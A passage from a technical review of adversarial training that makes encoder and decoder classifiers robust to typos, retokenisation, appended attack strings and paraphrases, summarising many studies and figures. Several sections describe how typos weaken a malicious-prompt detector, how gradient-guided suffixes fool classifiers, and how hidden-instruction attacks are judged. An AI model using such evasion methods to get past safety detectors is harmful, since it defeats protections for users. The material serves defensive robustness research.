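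*Latent Undertow* also tested a detector of malicious prompts that reads only the vector at the end of the user's message. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts, it caught 97.4% of malicious ones. A few ordinary typing errors per message lowered that rate by 12.0 points. After training on text with random typing errors, the detector still lost 3.7 points. Appending a short, fixed text to the message, reading the vector at the end of that text, and retraining the detector for the new position reduced the loss to 0.6 points. A more complex classifier at the original position lost 12.5 points, so the weakness came from the position, not the detector's simplicity.

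However, moving the readout has not been shown to work better than adversarial fine-tuning. The training on typing errors changed only the small detector, so Llama itself could not learn to repair them. The training errors were also random, not chosen to do the most damage. The new readout's smaller drop from typing errors did not carry over to datasets left out of training, where typing errors lowered the score by 4.5 points with the new readout and 3.5 with the old one. The new readout still caught more malicious prompts overall on those datasets.

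Combining several positions does not always help either. *Pool Me Wisely* (2025) suggests that averaging vectors may smooth out adversarial noise, but it tested attacks only on images. In *Latent Undertow*, detectors that used the whole message lost at most half a point when the errors were close together. When the errors were spread through the whole message, a detector that averaged over all positions lost 16.8 points, while the single-position detector lost 6.9. A detector that learned how much weight to give each position lost 3.8.

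The readout could also make embedding-space training uneven. A single $\ell_2$ step divides the shift among the tokens in proportion to their gradients. If the loss depends most on the tokens next to the readout, those tokens receive most of the shift, and the model gets little training on changes elsewhere. To test this, researchers could fine-tune the same decoder with three readouts (the last token, a learned average and a generated label), each with and without adversarial training. They would have to run the attack separately against each version, because the most damaging change may depend on the readout.

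### One typo, several tokens

As with "natuee", a typo can break a word into several tokens. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, illustrate tokenisation with a small vocabulary that contains every single letter, along with "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution". With this vocabulary, "revolution" is one token. If someone types "revolutoin", the longest pieces that fit are

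re | v | ol | u | t | o | i | n

and one token has become eight. Both the spelling and the segmentation have changed. Researchers can change the segmentation alone by giving the model the correctly spelt word as "re", "v", "ol" and "ution". Someone who can only send text to a model cannot normally do this, but it helps to separate the two effects of a typo.

Steger and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on questions about the letters in words. Its accuracy was 94.0% with the standard tokenisation and 29.8 points lower with random ones. Fine-tuning on random tokenisations reduced this gap to 0.3 points or removed it, depending on how they sampled the tokenisations, and accuracy with the standard tokenisation stayed at about 95%. Under an attack that searched for the most damaging tokenisation, accuracy was 6.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 69.6% after the best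 version of fine-tuning on random tokenisations.

Questions about letters are unusually sensitive to segmentation. On six ordinary multiple-choice tests, random tokenisation lowered the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama by 1.9 to 7.4 points. Even so, the experiment suggests that random training, which takes little compute, can protect a decoder against the worst case when the perturbations only change how the text is split. It may protect less well against typos, which also remove some of the information in the spelling.

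Segmentation also complicates comparisons between perturbation types. When Chan and colleagues replaced 5% of characters in GPT-2's input, the generated text changed about three times as much as when they replaced 5% of tokens. But equal percentages do not mean equally large changes to the input. When 5% of characters are replaced, a five-letter word has a 23% chance of containing at least one replaced character (1 − 0.95⁵), and each replacement can split a token.

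If segmentation causes most of the damage, a model whose tokens change less under typos should gain less from adversarial training on them. But tokenisation methods do not divide cleanly between encoders and decoders. RoBERTa and BERT are both encoders, but RoBERTa builds its tokens from bytes, as the decoder GPT-2 does, while BERT uses a different method. The matched encoders and decoders that Weller and colleagues trained also share a tokeniser.

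An experiment on a single model could separate the two effects of a typo, wrong letters and broken tokens. It would use three kinds of input: correctly spelt words split into different tokens, typos that keep the number of tokens, and typos that increase it. Training on each kind and testing on the other two would show whether the model learns to handle wrong letters, broken tokens or both. Repeating this with a matched encoder and decoder would show whether the result depends on the architecture.

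### What pretraining has already taught the model

Encoders usually learn by masked prediction and decoders by next-token prediction. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes next-token prediction as a special case of masked prediction in which everything to the right is hidden.

A robust classifier has to infer a misspelt word from its context. Encoders might have an advantage because masked prediction trains them to do something similar with hidden words. But the similarity is limited, because a marker usually shows where a word is hidden, while a typo or a bad synonym gives misleading information with no marker.

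The training data may matter more than the training objective. BERT was trained mostly on books and Wikipedia, which contain few typos, whereas recent decoders are trained on huge amounts of unedited web text. A model trained on text with many misspellings should gain less from further training on random typos. It could still gain from adversarial examples, because an attack searches for unusual alterations that the model handles badly.

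In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) show that a decoder becomes more tolerant of altered input without special training. They followed OLMo-2-7B through pretraining and measured how far a typo or a non-standard tokenisation moved the vector of a prompt's last token. For non-standard tokenisations, the shift shrank considerably in most layers but did not disappear, and typos followed a similar pattern. The average shift grew in the final layer, but that layer only rescales the previous layer's vectors, so part of the growth may come from the rescaling.

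The model's performance on programming problems with non-standard tokenisation improved gradually during pretraining and then sharply during instruction tuning. Performance with standard tokenisation improved at the same time, so greater general ability may explain much of the change. Either way, an instruction-tuned decoder and a BERT model are already very different when adversarial training begins.

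Researchers have compared the two objectives more carefully on clean text. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) found that training on next-token prediction and then on masked prediction worked better than masked prediction alone. Weller and colleagues had less success converting finished decoders into encoders. After 50 billion further tokens of masked training, a 1-billion-parameter decoder was still less accurate on an inference task than a 400-million-parameter model trained as an encoder from the start. Neither result shows which objective leaves a model easier to make robust.

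A model needs a causal mask to learn anything useful from next-token prediction, because without one it could copy the next token from its input. Masked prediction works with or without a causal mask, so researchers should isolate the effect of the objective by keeping the mask and pretraining one model on masked prediction and another on next-token prediction. They could study the effect of the data separately by pretraining one model on raw web text and an otherwise identical model on a copy with corrected spelling, then measuring what adversarial fine-tuning adds to each.

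### Large models and small updates

Developers can afford to update every parameter of BERT, but they often adapt larger decoders with LoRA. For a frozen weight matrix $W$, the update is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 4, $B$ has four columns and $A$ has four rows, so LoRA trains only 32,768 numbers. This update might be too small to teach the model a new way of handling altered text. It might also interfere with what the model already does well, since the same update applies to altered and unaltered inputs.

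Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, trained rank-4 updates on school maths problems with six kinds of random alteration, including typos, scanning errors and words replaced by homophones. They applied the updates to groups of about five layers or to all layers at once. The table shows the change in accuracy on altered problems, in points, relative to the original model.

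| Model | First layers | Worst group of layers | Deepest layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | −1.4 | −5.3 | +0.2 | −8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.6 | −7.8 | +0.3 | −13.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | −2.5 | −6.4 | +1.1 | −9.9 |

When the update covered every layer, training on altered problems made all three models worse at solving them. Accuracy on unaltered problems also fell, by 8.1 to 14.1 points. Labiosa and colleagues argue that changing an early layer disrupts all the layers after it, and they found that updates to earlier layers did change the model's processing of unaltered text more. Updating only the deepest layers avoided most of the disruption but gained at most 1.1 points.

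This is a warning about one way of using LoRA, not yet evidence that adversarial training fails on decoders. The updated models were compared only with models that had no update, not with models updated on clean problems, so it is unclear whether the altered text or fine-tuning on maths solutions caused the harm. The learning rate also matters. Mistral-7B got worse wherever the researchers placed the update, but the harm disappeared in the one case they repeated with a lower learning rate. Multiple-choice questions, which need only a short answer, are closer to classification than long calculations are, and the largest reliable loss on them was 1.8 points.

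Model size can also influence how the effect of an alteration changes across layers. Labiosa and colleagues compared the average direction of the vectors with and without alterations at every layer. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, the difference was largest in the early layers and then shrank. In Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5, it generally grew towards the output, and this growth was stronger in larger Qwen models. The difference in the deepest third of the layers was 1.6 times that in the first third at 1.5 billion parameters, and 4.1 times at 14 billion.

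A larger internal difference does not always mean more errors. With three further kinds of typo, the final difference was about five times larger in Llama-3-8B than in Phi-3.5, yet Llama kept 87% to 90% of its correct answers and Phi kept 60% to 72%. Measurements of internal vectors therefore cannot replace tests of accuracy. These five decoders also vary enough that it is risky to generalise from one to the others.

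Neither size nor LoRA is specific to decoders, so to isolate the effect of architecture, researchers could fine-tune an encoder and a decoder of the same size with full updates and with LoRA, on clean and on adversarial text. They would need to choose the learning rate separately for each combination, because a poorly chosen one could look like a weakness of the architecture.

### Instructions alongside the text

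A fine-tuned BERT classifier usually receives only the text to classify. A prompted decoder also receives instructions and sometimes solved examples, so researchers defining the perturbation set have to specify which parts of the prompt an attacker may change. A user can usually alter the text but not the developer's instructions, so perturbing both measures robustness to a different attack than perturbing the text alone.

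The order of the instruction and the review matters because the causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If the instruction comes first, the review can't change the instruction's vectors, and the model processes the review with the task already in its context. If the instruction comes last, its vectors can combine information from the whole review, including any alterations. A model adversarially trained with one order might therefore be less robust with the other.

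Prompts can also change robustness without any update to the parameters. Steger and colleagues gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama ten solved questions about letters before each test question. On test questions with random tokenisation, accuracy was 70.3% when the solved examples used the standard tokenisation and up to 81.8% when they used random ones. Sijan and colleagues found that adding definitions of the event types to the prompt, in both training and testing, raised the scores of all the decoders they tested but did not reliably reduce the loss from noise. The average loss fell from 6.9 points to 2.6 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama but rose from 2.9 to 4.0 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma.

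A gain from adversarial training could depend on the prompt. To test this, researchers could train a decoder with one prompt and then attack it under several others, altering only the text to be classified. A decoder with a classification layer and no instruction would most closely match an encoder.

### Different starting points

Like the attack success rate, the share of its performance that a model keeps on altered text can mislead when the models compared have different accuracies on clean text. *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models* (Neerudu, Oota and colleagues, 2023) divided each model's score on altered text by its score on clean text and concluded that GPT-2 was more robust than BERT. On film reviews with 10% of characters replaced, GPT-2 kept 86% of its accuracy and BERT kept 84%. But BERT was more accurate on the original reviews (93.5% against 91.3%), so both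 models classified about 78.5% of the altered reviews correctly.

The difference on paraphrase detection was much larger. GPT-2 kept 97% of its accuracy and BERT only 43%. But GPT-2's accuracy on clean text was only 72.1%, and about two thirds of the sentence pairs in that dataset are paraphrases. A model that always answered "paraphrase" would score almost as well and would lose no accuracy on altered text. BERT's loss of accuracy is real, but GPT-2's stability is not good evidence that it understood the altered sentences.

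Chan and colleagues found a similar problem when comparing decoders. The average loss of the GPT-2 models was 0.59 higher than that of the Qwen2.5 models on clean text and 0.44 higher with 5% of tokens replaced at random, so the replacements raised the GPT-2 models' loss by less than the Qwen2.5 models'. The two families also differ in tokeniser, size and training history, and Chan and colleagues do not attribute the result to any one of these.

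For adversarial training, the useful quantity is the difference between two gains. If $A$ is accuracy under attack, it is

$$\big(A_{\text{decoder}}^{\text{adversarial}} - A_{\text{decoder}}^{\text{ordinary}}\big) - \big(A_{\text{encoder}}^{\text{adversarial}} - A_{\text{encoder}}^{\text{ordinary}}\big).$$

A negative result would mean that adversarial training helped the decoder less than the encoder. For example, if accuracy under attack rises from 20% to 35% for an encoder and from 30% to 38% for a decoder, the result is 8 − 15 = −7 points, even though the decoder is still more robust.

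The matched pairs from Weller and colleagues suit this measurement well. Researchers would still have to use the same readout, labelled texts and fine-tuning method for both models in a pair, generate new attacks against each trained model, and recalibrate each model's confidence to check for false robustness. Any remaining difference would come from the attention mask and the pretraining objective together. The pairs only go up to 1 billion parameters, so the result might not hold for the larger Llama and Qwen models.

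## Adversarial fine-tuning of decoder-based classifiers

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest direct test of adversarial training on decoder-based classifiers. The training made decoders of very different sizes much harder to fool, at least with attacks that add a short string of tokens and leave the original wording alone. Evidence on typos, synonyms and paraphrases is much thinner. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues trained no encoders for comparison, so their results cannot show which architecture gains more.

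### Models, tasks and attacks

Pythia is a family of decoders that share the same design and training texts and differ mainly in size, so it is well suited to measuring the effect of size. Howe and colleagues replaced the next-token prediction layer with a classification layer, which left models of 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They did the same with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and adversarially trained those with up to 7 billion. They first trained each classifier on 20,000 ordinary examples of its task.

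The table lists the six tasks and the lowest clean accuracy (%) recorded on each for the smallest and largest Pythia models. The Qwen2.5 results cover only the first four tasks.

| Task | What the model decides | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98.0 | 99.0 |
| IMDB | Whether a long film review is positive | 86.1 | 95.5 |
| Helpful | Which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful | 60.9 | 60.9 |
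| Harmless | Which of two chatbot conversations is more harmless | 59.4 | 68.8 |
| PasswordMatch | Whether two passwords are the same | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| WordLength | Which of two words is longer | 87.6 | 96.0 |

On the two conversation tasks, the models do only slightly better than guessing, so their accuracy under attack is low even when the attack success rate is low.

All three attacks in the study add tokens after the text. One tries random strings, another uses gradients to improve a string, much as HotFlip does, and the third builds a string token by token with a beam search. The added tokens almost never change the correct label, because a few stray tokens after a positive review do not make it negative. Howe and colleagues checked this by hand on a sample.

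Success against attacks that append a string is weak evidence of robustness to typos, synonyms or paraphrase. An appended string leaves every original word in place, so a classifier can resist it by discounting some odd tokens near the end. When a word is misspelt or replaced, the classifier has to infer the original word or classify the text without it.

### Size without adversarial training

Before adversarial training, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not others. On IMDB film reviews, the gradient-guided attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On Spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no visible difference on WordLength. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless but not on Spam.

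The effect of the attacker's effort was much more regular. Let $\rho$ be the attack success rate and $\kappa$ the computation spent on attacking one text. Howe and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the odds against the logarithm of $\kappa$, which amounts to

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = 10^{b}\,\kappa^{a}.$$

If $a = 1$, doubling the computation doubles the odds. A success rate of 1% (odds of 1 to 99) then becomes about 2%, and a rate of 50% becomes 67%. On this curve, the success rate keeps rising toward 100% as computation increases.

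### The training loop

Adversarial training started from the finished classifiers and ran in rounds:

1. Attack 200 training texts, using the current model, and add the results to a pool.
2. Draw 1,000 examples, of which at most 800 come from the pool and the rest from the 20,000 clean texts.
3. Train the model on them and save a copy.
4. Start the next round with a stronger attack.

In round 1, the model trains on 200 attacked texts and 800 clean ones. By round 4, it trains on 800 attacked texts and 200 clean ones. From then on, the pool holds more attacked texts than a round can use, and sampling favours those that are recent or have a high loss.

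The pool is a compromise between attacking once and attacking again in every batch, which Ivgi and Berant compared on BERT. Old examples stay in use after the model has changed, but each round adds some that fool the current version. An attack of fixed strength hardly ever succeeds in later rounds, so Howe and colleagues increased the gradient-guided attack from 8 search steps to 64 over the course of training. They ran 5 rounds on the largest Pythia model and 60 on the smallest to spend similar amounts of computation on every model.

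### What the training achieved

On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds, which used only 1,000 attacked texts. With more rounds, the rate fell below 5% for models of all sizes, and clean accuracy usually stayed the same or rose. The protection also held against a search of 128 steps, twice the longest used in training.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. They still needed more computation because each attack and training step runs through a larger network. Where a larger model was more robust to begin with, training preserved its advantage but did not increase it.

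These reductions are much larger than most of those on encoders, but the comparison is unfair. TextFooler can change any content word in a review, and the possible substitutions differ from review to review. Here the same kind of perturbation appears in the same place every time, so the model may simply learn to recognise it.

### Other attacks and other positions

Training on the gradient-guided attack also protected models of every size against the weaker beam search attack. Training on a weak attack gave poor protection against a strong one. After training on random strings, the success rate of the gradient-guided attack on small Pythia models fell from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models gained less. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models learn a simple rule for spotting unexpected text at the end of the input, and that larger models already have what this rule provides.

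Howe and colleagues also took models trained against strings added at the end of the text and tested them with the string in other positions. When the attack inserted it 90% of the way through, large Pythia models kept most of the protection they had gained, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. The smallest Qwen2.5 model kept its protection on Spam but not on Harmless, which is a harder task. When the string came at the start, no model was reliably protected, though the researchers ran that test only once per model because it takes so much computation.

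The causal mask is one possible explanation. A string at the end affects only the last few vectors, so training on endings does little to prepare the model for the wider damage that a string at the start can cause. But an encoder trained only on endings might fail in the same way, because its training included no strings at the start. Training a matched encoder and decoder with strings at random positions would help separate the two explanations.

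### Attack compute and defence compute

Howe and colleagues also asked how much an attacker must spend to keep up with a defender. For each model, they plotted the computation needed to reach a 2% success rate on one text, $A$, against the computation spent on adversarial training, $D$. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line with slope $s$ means

$$A = c\,D^{s}.$$

With a slope of 1, the attacker has to double its compute whenever the defender does. The measured slopes were all below 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $s = 0.5$ and $c = 1$. Training with 100 units of compute then forces the attacker to use 10 units per text, and quadrupling the training compute to 400 units only doubles the attacker's compute to 20 units per text.

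However, the curves for larger models lie higher. If a larger model has $c = 3$, 400 units of training force the attacker to use 60 units. A defender who moves from the small model with 100 units of training to the large one with 400 uses four times as many units, while the attacker needs six times as many. This is why Howe and colleagues say that defence could eventually gain the advantage, even though attack has the advantage at every model size they tested.

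That extrapolation assumes that the curves keep rising beyond 12 billion parameters. It also assumes that attackers respond only by putting more compute into the attack the defender trained against, but the slopes were already worse for the defender when the attack or its position changed. In addition, $D$ includes the compute for adversarial training but not for pretraining the larger model, which takes vastly more. A developer can ignore the pretraining compute only if they would have built the larger model anyway.

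The slope describes how compute requirements grow, not which side uses more. A defender trains the model once, while an attacker needs additional compute for every text. For example, adversarial training of Pythia on spam classification used 0.001% of the pretraining compute and lowered an attack's success rate from 50% to under 10%. The attack used a millionth of the pretraining compute on each text, so the adversarial training took only as much compute as attacking ten emails.

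### Training on shifted vectors instead of text

The search for damaging strings takes up most of the computation in this loop. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared this search with methods that shift vectors inside the network. They used three of the same tasks and read each classification from the last token's vector.

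One alternative applied PGD to the embeddings and updated the model with LoRA. Another, latent adversarial training, shifts the vectors at a middle layer instead of the embeddings, and here it updated every parameter. The proposed method also shifts middle-layer vectors, but it trains only a small correction at one layer, at most 0.02% of the parameters. It computes the shifts on a copy of the model with a quarter of the feed-forward neurons removed. It used 30% less computation per step than full latent training.

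The table gives the success rate (%) of the gradient-guided attack. The first three columns of figures are for film reviews, and the last two are for Pythia-1.4B on other tasks.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia, spam | Pythia, passwords |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97 | 99 | 97 | 96 | 92 |
| Attacked text, in rounds | 58 | 35 | 19 | 11 | 4 |
| Shifted embeddings, LoRA | 8 | 35 | 19 | – | – |
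| Shifted middle layer, all parameters | 2 | 10 | 14 | 29 | 88 |
| Shifted middle layer, small correction | 15 | 26 | 33 | 8 | 52 |

On film reviews, training on shifted vectors matched or beat training on attacked text for Llama and Qwen. This is surprising because embedding-space training had gained encoders only a few points against TextFooler. The low figure for Llama with LoRA also shows that small updates can still produce large gains. The losses that Labiosa and colleagues measured on maths problems had left this in doubt.

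However, the comparison favours the vector methods in several ways. Full latent training shifted only the last 20 tokens, where the attack adds its string. For Llama, the text-based loop used attacks of at most 23 search steps, compared with 64 in the original study, and the test attack ran for only ten steps. Each figure comes from about 100 texts, so the difference between 2% and 8% is about six reviews.

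Against Qwen with the small correction, random strings succeeded 38% of the time and the gradient-guided attack 26%, even though the random search tried fewer strings. This is a warning sign of false robustness, because a gradient-guided search should outperform random guessing unless the gradient has become a poor guide. He and colleagues suggest instead that random strings exploit a bias towards classifying negative reviews as positive. A longer attack would help to determine which explanation is right.

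The password task clearly had the opposite result. Its texts have only 12 to 20 tokens, so ten added tokens change much of the input. The attack still succeeded 88% of the time after full latent training, compared with 4% after training on attacked text. Training on small shifts inside the network seems to be a poor substitute for training on large changes to the text. Embedding-space training on encoders had the same weakness.

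The correction's effect also depends heavily on which tokens and layers it covers. On film reviews with Pythia-1.4B, the attack succeeded 61% of the time when the correction covered only the last token's vector, compared with 26% when it covered the last 20 tokens. With the narrower correction, attention carried the damage from neighbouring tokens into the readout. Corrections in a very late layer did little, probably because the damage had already spread. Labiosa and colleagues found that updates to the deepest layers harmed a model least, so the layers that are safest to change may be ones where a correction repairs little.

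### From added strings to altered spelling

A recent result on an encoder suggests that a classifier's robustness to added text may say little about its robustness to character edits. In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and Akhil P (2026) fine-tuned Laya, a classifier built on ModernBERT that chooses among named options, on four kinds of altered text, including typos, lookalike letters and sentences that tell the model which label to choose. When such sentences were newly worded, they succeeded in 3% of attacks on this model, compared with 33% on a model trained on the same number of unaltered examples. Character edits succeeded in 20% of attacks, compared with 25%, even though the training had included character edits.

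The 3% is also an average over fixed sentences. When the attacker could try 34 unfamiliar strings on each text and keep the best, the success rate against the fine-tuned model was 58%, compared with 5% for the average string. Khan and Akhil P used synthetic texts and one base model, so the exact figures may not apply to other classifiers.

The closest thing to a direct test of spelling perturbations on a causal model involves CLIP, a pair of OpenAI networks that represent images and captions as vectors in the same space. CLIP's text network is called an encoder, but it has a causal mask and takes the caption's vector from the last token. Unlike Llama or Qwen, it was trained to match captions with images rather than to predict the next token.

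*Robustness in Both Domains* introduces LEAF, a method for adversarially fine-tuning this network on character edits. LEAF needs no labels. If $f_0$ is the original network and $f_\theta$ the one in training, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_x \max_{x' \in S(x)} \big\|f_0(x) - f_\theta(x')\big\|_2^2,$$

where $S(x)$ contains the versions of caption $x$ with one edited character. The network learns to give the altered caption the vector that the original caption used to have. Its target is a fixed vector that differs from caption to caption, so it cannot do well by ignoring its input, which is a danger in virtual adversarial training.

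The inner search first tries a space at 50 random positions, one at a time, and keeps the position with the highest loss. It then tries 50 random characters at that position and keeps the one with the highest loss. The number of trials does not depend on caption length, so the method can attack a whole batch at once. Attacking a batch of 128 captions took 3.2 seconds, compared with 118 seconds for Charmer, a more thorough attack. After one epoch, the two methods gave almost the same robustness (59.8% and 60.2% accuracy under attack).

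To classify news, the researchers chose a picture for each topic and assigned each article to the topic whose picture had the nearest vector. The original text network was 74.4% accurate, but Charmer lowered this to 44.7% by editing a single character. After LEAF training, accuracy was 73.9% on clean text and 60.1% under attack. Although LEAF trained the network only on single edits, it also improved accuracy against attacks with up to five.

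Training on random edits improved accuracy under attack about half as much as training on the worst edits. In a version of the experiment that also used a robust image network, this accuracy was 44.5% before training on text, 54.4% after training on one random edit per caption, and 63.2% after training on the worst of 50. Ivgi and Berant had earlier found a similar pattern with synonyms on BERT.

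Invalid alterations were a problem here too. Changing one letter turns "bear" into "beer", so LEAF rejects edits that create new English words. Without this rule, accuracy under attack on news rose slightly further, to 66.3%, but image recognition accuracy fell from 74.7% to 65.5%, compared with 72.6% with the rule.

These results make it unlikely that a causal mask prevents a model from learning to tolerate typos. They are weaker evidence about classifiers built on Llama or Qwen, which are much larger and were trained on far more misspelt text. The study did not test synonyms, because word substitutions often change the meaning.

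### GPT-3 and simple rules

An earlier experiment used a true decoder and a wider range of edits. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) examined whether a model can describe the rule it uses to classify text. This required a model that reliably followed a known rule, such as "contains the word 'lizard'". They gave 32 labelled strings of five words each to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which then answered "True" or "False" for a new string.

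One study first fine-tuned GPT-3 on 300 ordinary examples and kept the ten classification rules, out of 29, on which the model then made no mistakes. It then fine-tuned the model on 500 examples altered in ways such as changed word order, misspellings and extra spaces. After this, the model scored above 90% on all ten rules, with and without alterations. However, the altered test examples used the same kinds of alteration as the training examples.

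In a separate test, Sherburn and colleagues took the three most effective kinds of alteration and retrained the model three times, leaving out a different kind each time. Accuracy on the omitted kind was above 90% on all ten rules for inserted instructions, on six for extra spaces inside words, and on three for formatting marks. Protection against unfamiliar edits varied greatly by kind, even on rules chosen because the model had mastered them.

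The experiment also differs from a test of robustness to rewording because the rule determines the label, so several of the edits change the correct answer. If the rule requires the word "cat", replacing "cat" with the Spanish "gato" makes "False" correct. Misspelling "receive" does the same when the rule requires that word. GPT-3 had to learn to notice such changes, whereas a sentiment classifier should learn to ignore them. The experiment also used alterations fixed in advance and did not search for the ones most likely to fool the model.

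### The missing test

Searches of the preprint server arXiv in late 2026 found no study that adversarially fine-tuned a decoder-based label classifier on typos or synonyms and then tested it against the same kind of attack, though such work may exist elsewhere. The Qwen3 reranker and the Llama reward model that Tamber and colleagues trained on text edits come close, but they produce scores rather than labels. In *Latent Undertow*, only a small detector on top of Llama learned from typos, and the typos were random. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) adds paraphrases to adversarial training, but it tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an AI agent, not whether a reworded text keeps its label.

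The computation required does not seem enough to explain the gap. Suppose someone used TextFooler in Howe and colleagues' loop and ran five rounds on short reviews. TextFooler averaged 166 queries per text against BERT, so at that rate attacking 1,000 texts would take 166,000 forward passes. Ordinary fine-tuning for three epochs on 20,000 texts takes 60,000 training passes, each requiring about as much computation as three forward passes, which is equivalent to about 180,000 forward passes. The attacks would therefore take roughly as much computation as the fine-tuning, and somewhat more as the model became harder to fool.

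## Adversarial training of models that generate their answers

A classifier picks one of a few labels, but a chatbot can answer in any words. The min-max objective still applies, with a loss that covers a whole sequence of tokens. If the reference answer $y$ consists of the tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the loss is

$$L(\theta,x,y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

Suppose an answer has five tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9. The loss is 5 × 0.105, or 0.53. If a typo in the question lowers the probability of the first token to 0.2 and leaves the others unchanged, the loss rises to 2.03. This increase can understate the typo's effect, because the model receives the correct earlier tokens in training. When it answers a real question, it continues from its own first token, and if that token is wrong, the rest of the answer can be wrong too.

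A question may also have several correct answers, such as "1896" and "in 1896", but the loss is computed only against the reference wording. A search for the highest loss may therefore pick an altered question that the model still answers correctly in different words. Scoring has the same problem, since exact match counts only answers identical to a reference and F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Longer answers need a person or another language model to judge them.

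Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, study attacks that hide instructions in a document. They checked 1,024 outputs by hand and found that a crude judge made many errors. It looked for a telltale word and counted 67 failed attacks as successes, often because the word appeared inside a longer one, as "cat" does in "indicate". A stricter rule, which required nine calls to three judge models to all agree, made no errors on the same outputs.

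### Answering questions despite altered wording

In June 2026, Cohen and colleagues tested adversarial fine-tuning on classification and question answering. Their method, SDBN ("Small Data, Big Noise"), trains few parameters and has three versions, each with its own set of perturbations.

- The basic version uses a ball around the embeddings. It takes one FGSM step, which moves every coordinate by 0.0001.
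- SDBN-h adds real typos. For part of each batch, it picks a type of edit at random, such as deleting a letter, and applies it at every position in the text. It then uses the gradient to estimate which of the resulting versions raises the loss most.
- SDBN-p uses five or ten variants of each question, which GPT-5.2 writes under instructions to keep the expected answer. The method computes the actual loss on every variant and trains on the worst one.

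The typo version did best at identifying how two words are related. The table gives the percentage accuracy of DeBERTa after LoRA training on 1,000 clean examples.

| Training | Clean | Deleted letter | Swapped letters | Doubled letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.8 | 60.7 | 56.8 | 68.5 |
| Random noise in the embeddings | 89.1 | 61.2 | 57.2 | 69.4 |
| Adversarial shifts of the embeddings | 89.8 | 60.8 | 57.2 | 68.7 |
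| Adversarial shifts and single-character edits | 89.6 | 65.1 | 62.8 | 72.5 |

Training on single-character edits raised accuracy on text with deleted letters from 60.67% to 65.14%, while training that only shifted the embeddings raised accuracy by less than half a point on any kind of typo. It is unclear how much the search for the worst typo contributed, because many typos move the embeddings too far for the gradient to rank them reliably. Cohen and colleagues did not compare SDBN-h with training on random single-character edits, so the gain may come largely from exposure to typos rather than from the search.

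A second experiment compared LoRA with full fine-tuning by training DeBERTa on a small set of examples to sort bank customers' questions into 77 categories. Embedding shifts raised accuracy by an average of 19.6 points with LoRA, but by only 0.9 points with full fine-tuning. Cohen and colleagues suggest that training fewer parameters makes the adversarial signal more focused, whereas a fully trainable model can overfit to the shifted examples.

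There is a simpler explanation: the shifts seem mostly to have helped the model learn the task from little data, since LoRA gained 23.6 points on clean questions and 17.1 to 18.8 on altered ones. Similarly, for BERT with LoRA on the same questions, the shifts raised clean accuracy from 36.3% to 43.3% with 5% of the training data, but only from 91.6% to 91.8% with all of it. Accuracy also depends heavily on the size of the shift. With 1,000 training questions, BERT's accuracy was 72.9% at a shift of 0.0001 per coordinate, 63.0% at 0.001 and 4.4% at 0.01.

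Cohen and colleagues found their embedding version less effective when a decoder had to generate the answer. Their detailed results for decoders cover other embedding-space methods, including FreeLB, which averages gradients over several shifts of the embeddings. The table shows exact match on SQuAD, whose questions are about Wikipedia passages, and F1 on TweetQA, whose questions are about tweets. Every model was trained with LoRA on 200 examples.

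| Task and model | Test input | Ordinary | FreeLB | GPT-5.2 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, Llama-3.2-1B | Unaltered | 58.9 | 57.0 | 59.8 |
| SQuAD, Llama-3.2-1B | Sound-alike words | 47.3 | 44.0 | 52.2 |
| SQuAD, Qwen2.5-7B | Unaltered | 58.0 | 53.9 | 72.8 |
| SQuAD, Qwen2.5-7B | Neighbouring keys | 47.4 | 49.3 | 69.0 |
| TweetQA, Llama-2-7B | Unaltered | 68.1 | 76.6 | 80.8 |
| TweetQA, Llama-2-7B | Deleted letters | 51.6 | 60.6 | 65.6 |
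| TweetQA, Llama-3.2-1B | Unaltered | 65.5 | – | 67.2 |
| TweetQA, Llama-3.2-1B | Neighbouring keys | 43.2 | – | 50.6 |

FreeLB did worse than ordinary training on SQuAD, except that Qwen scored slightly higher on inputs with typos, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. On TweetQA it beat ordinary training by 8 to 9 points, with or without deleted letters. The basic embedding shifts raised DeBERTa's SQuAD scores by 2.4 to 2.8 points. This may reflect a difference between encoders and decoders, but DeBERTa had 500 training examples and used a different embedding method.

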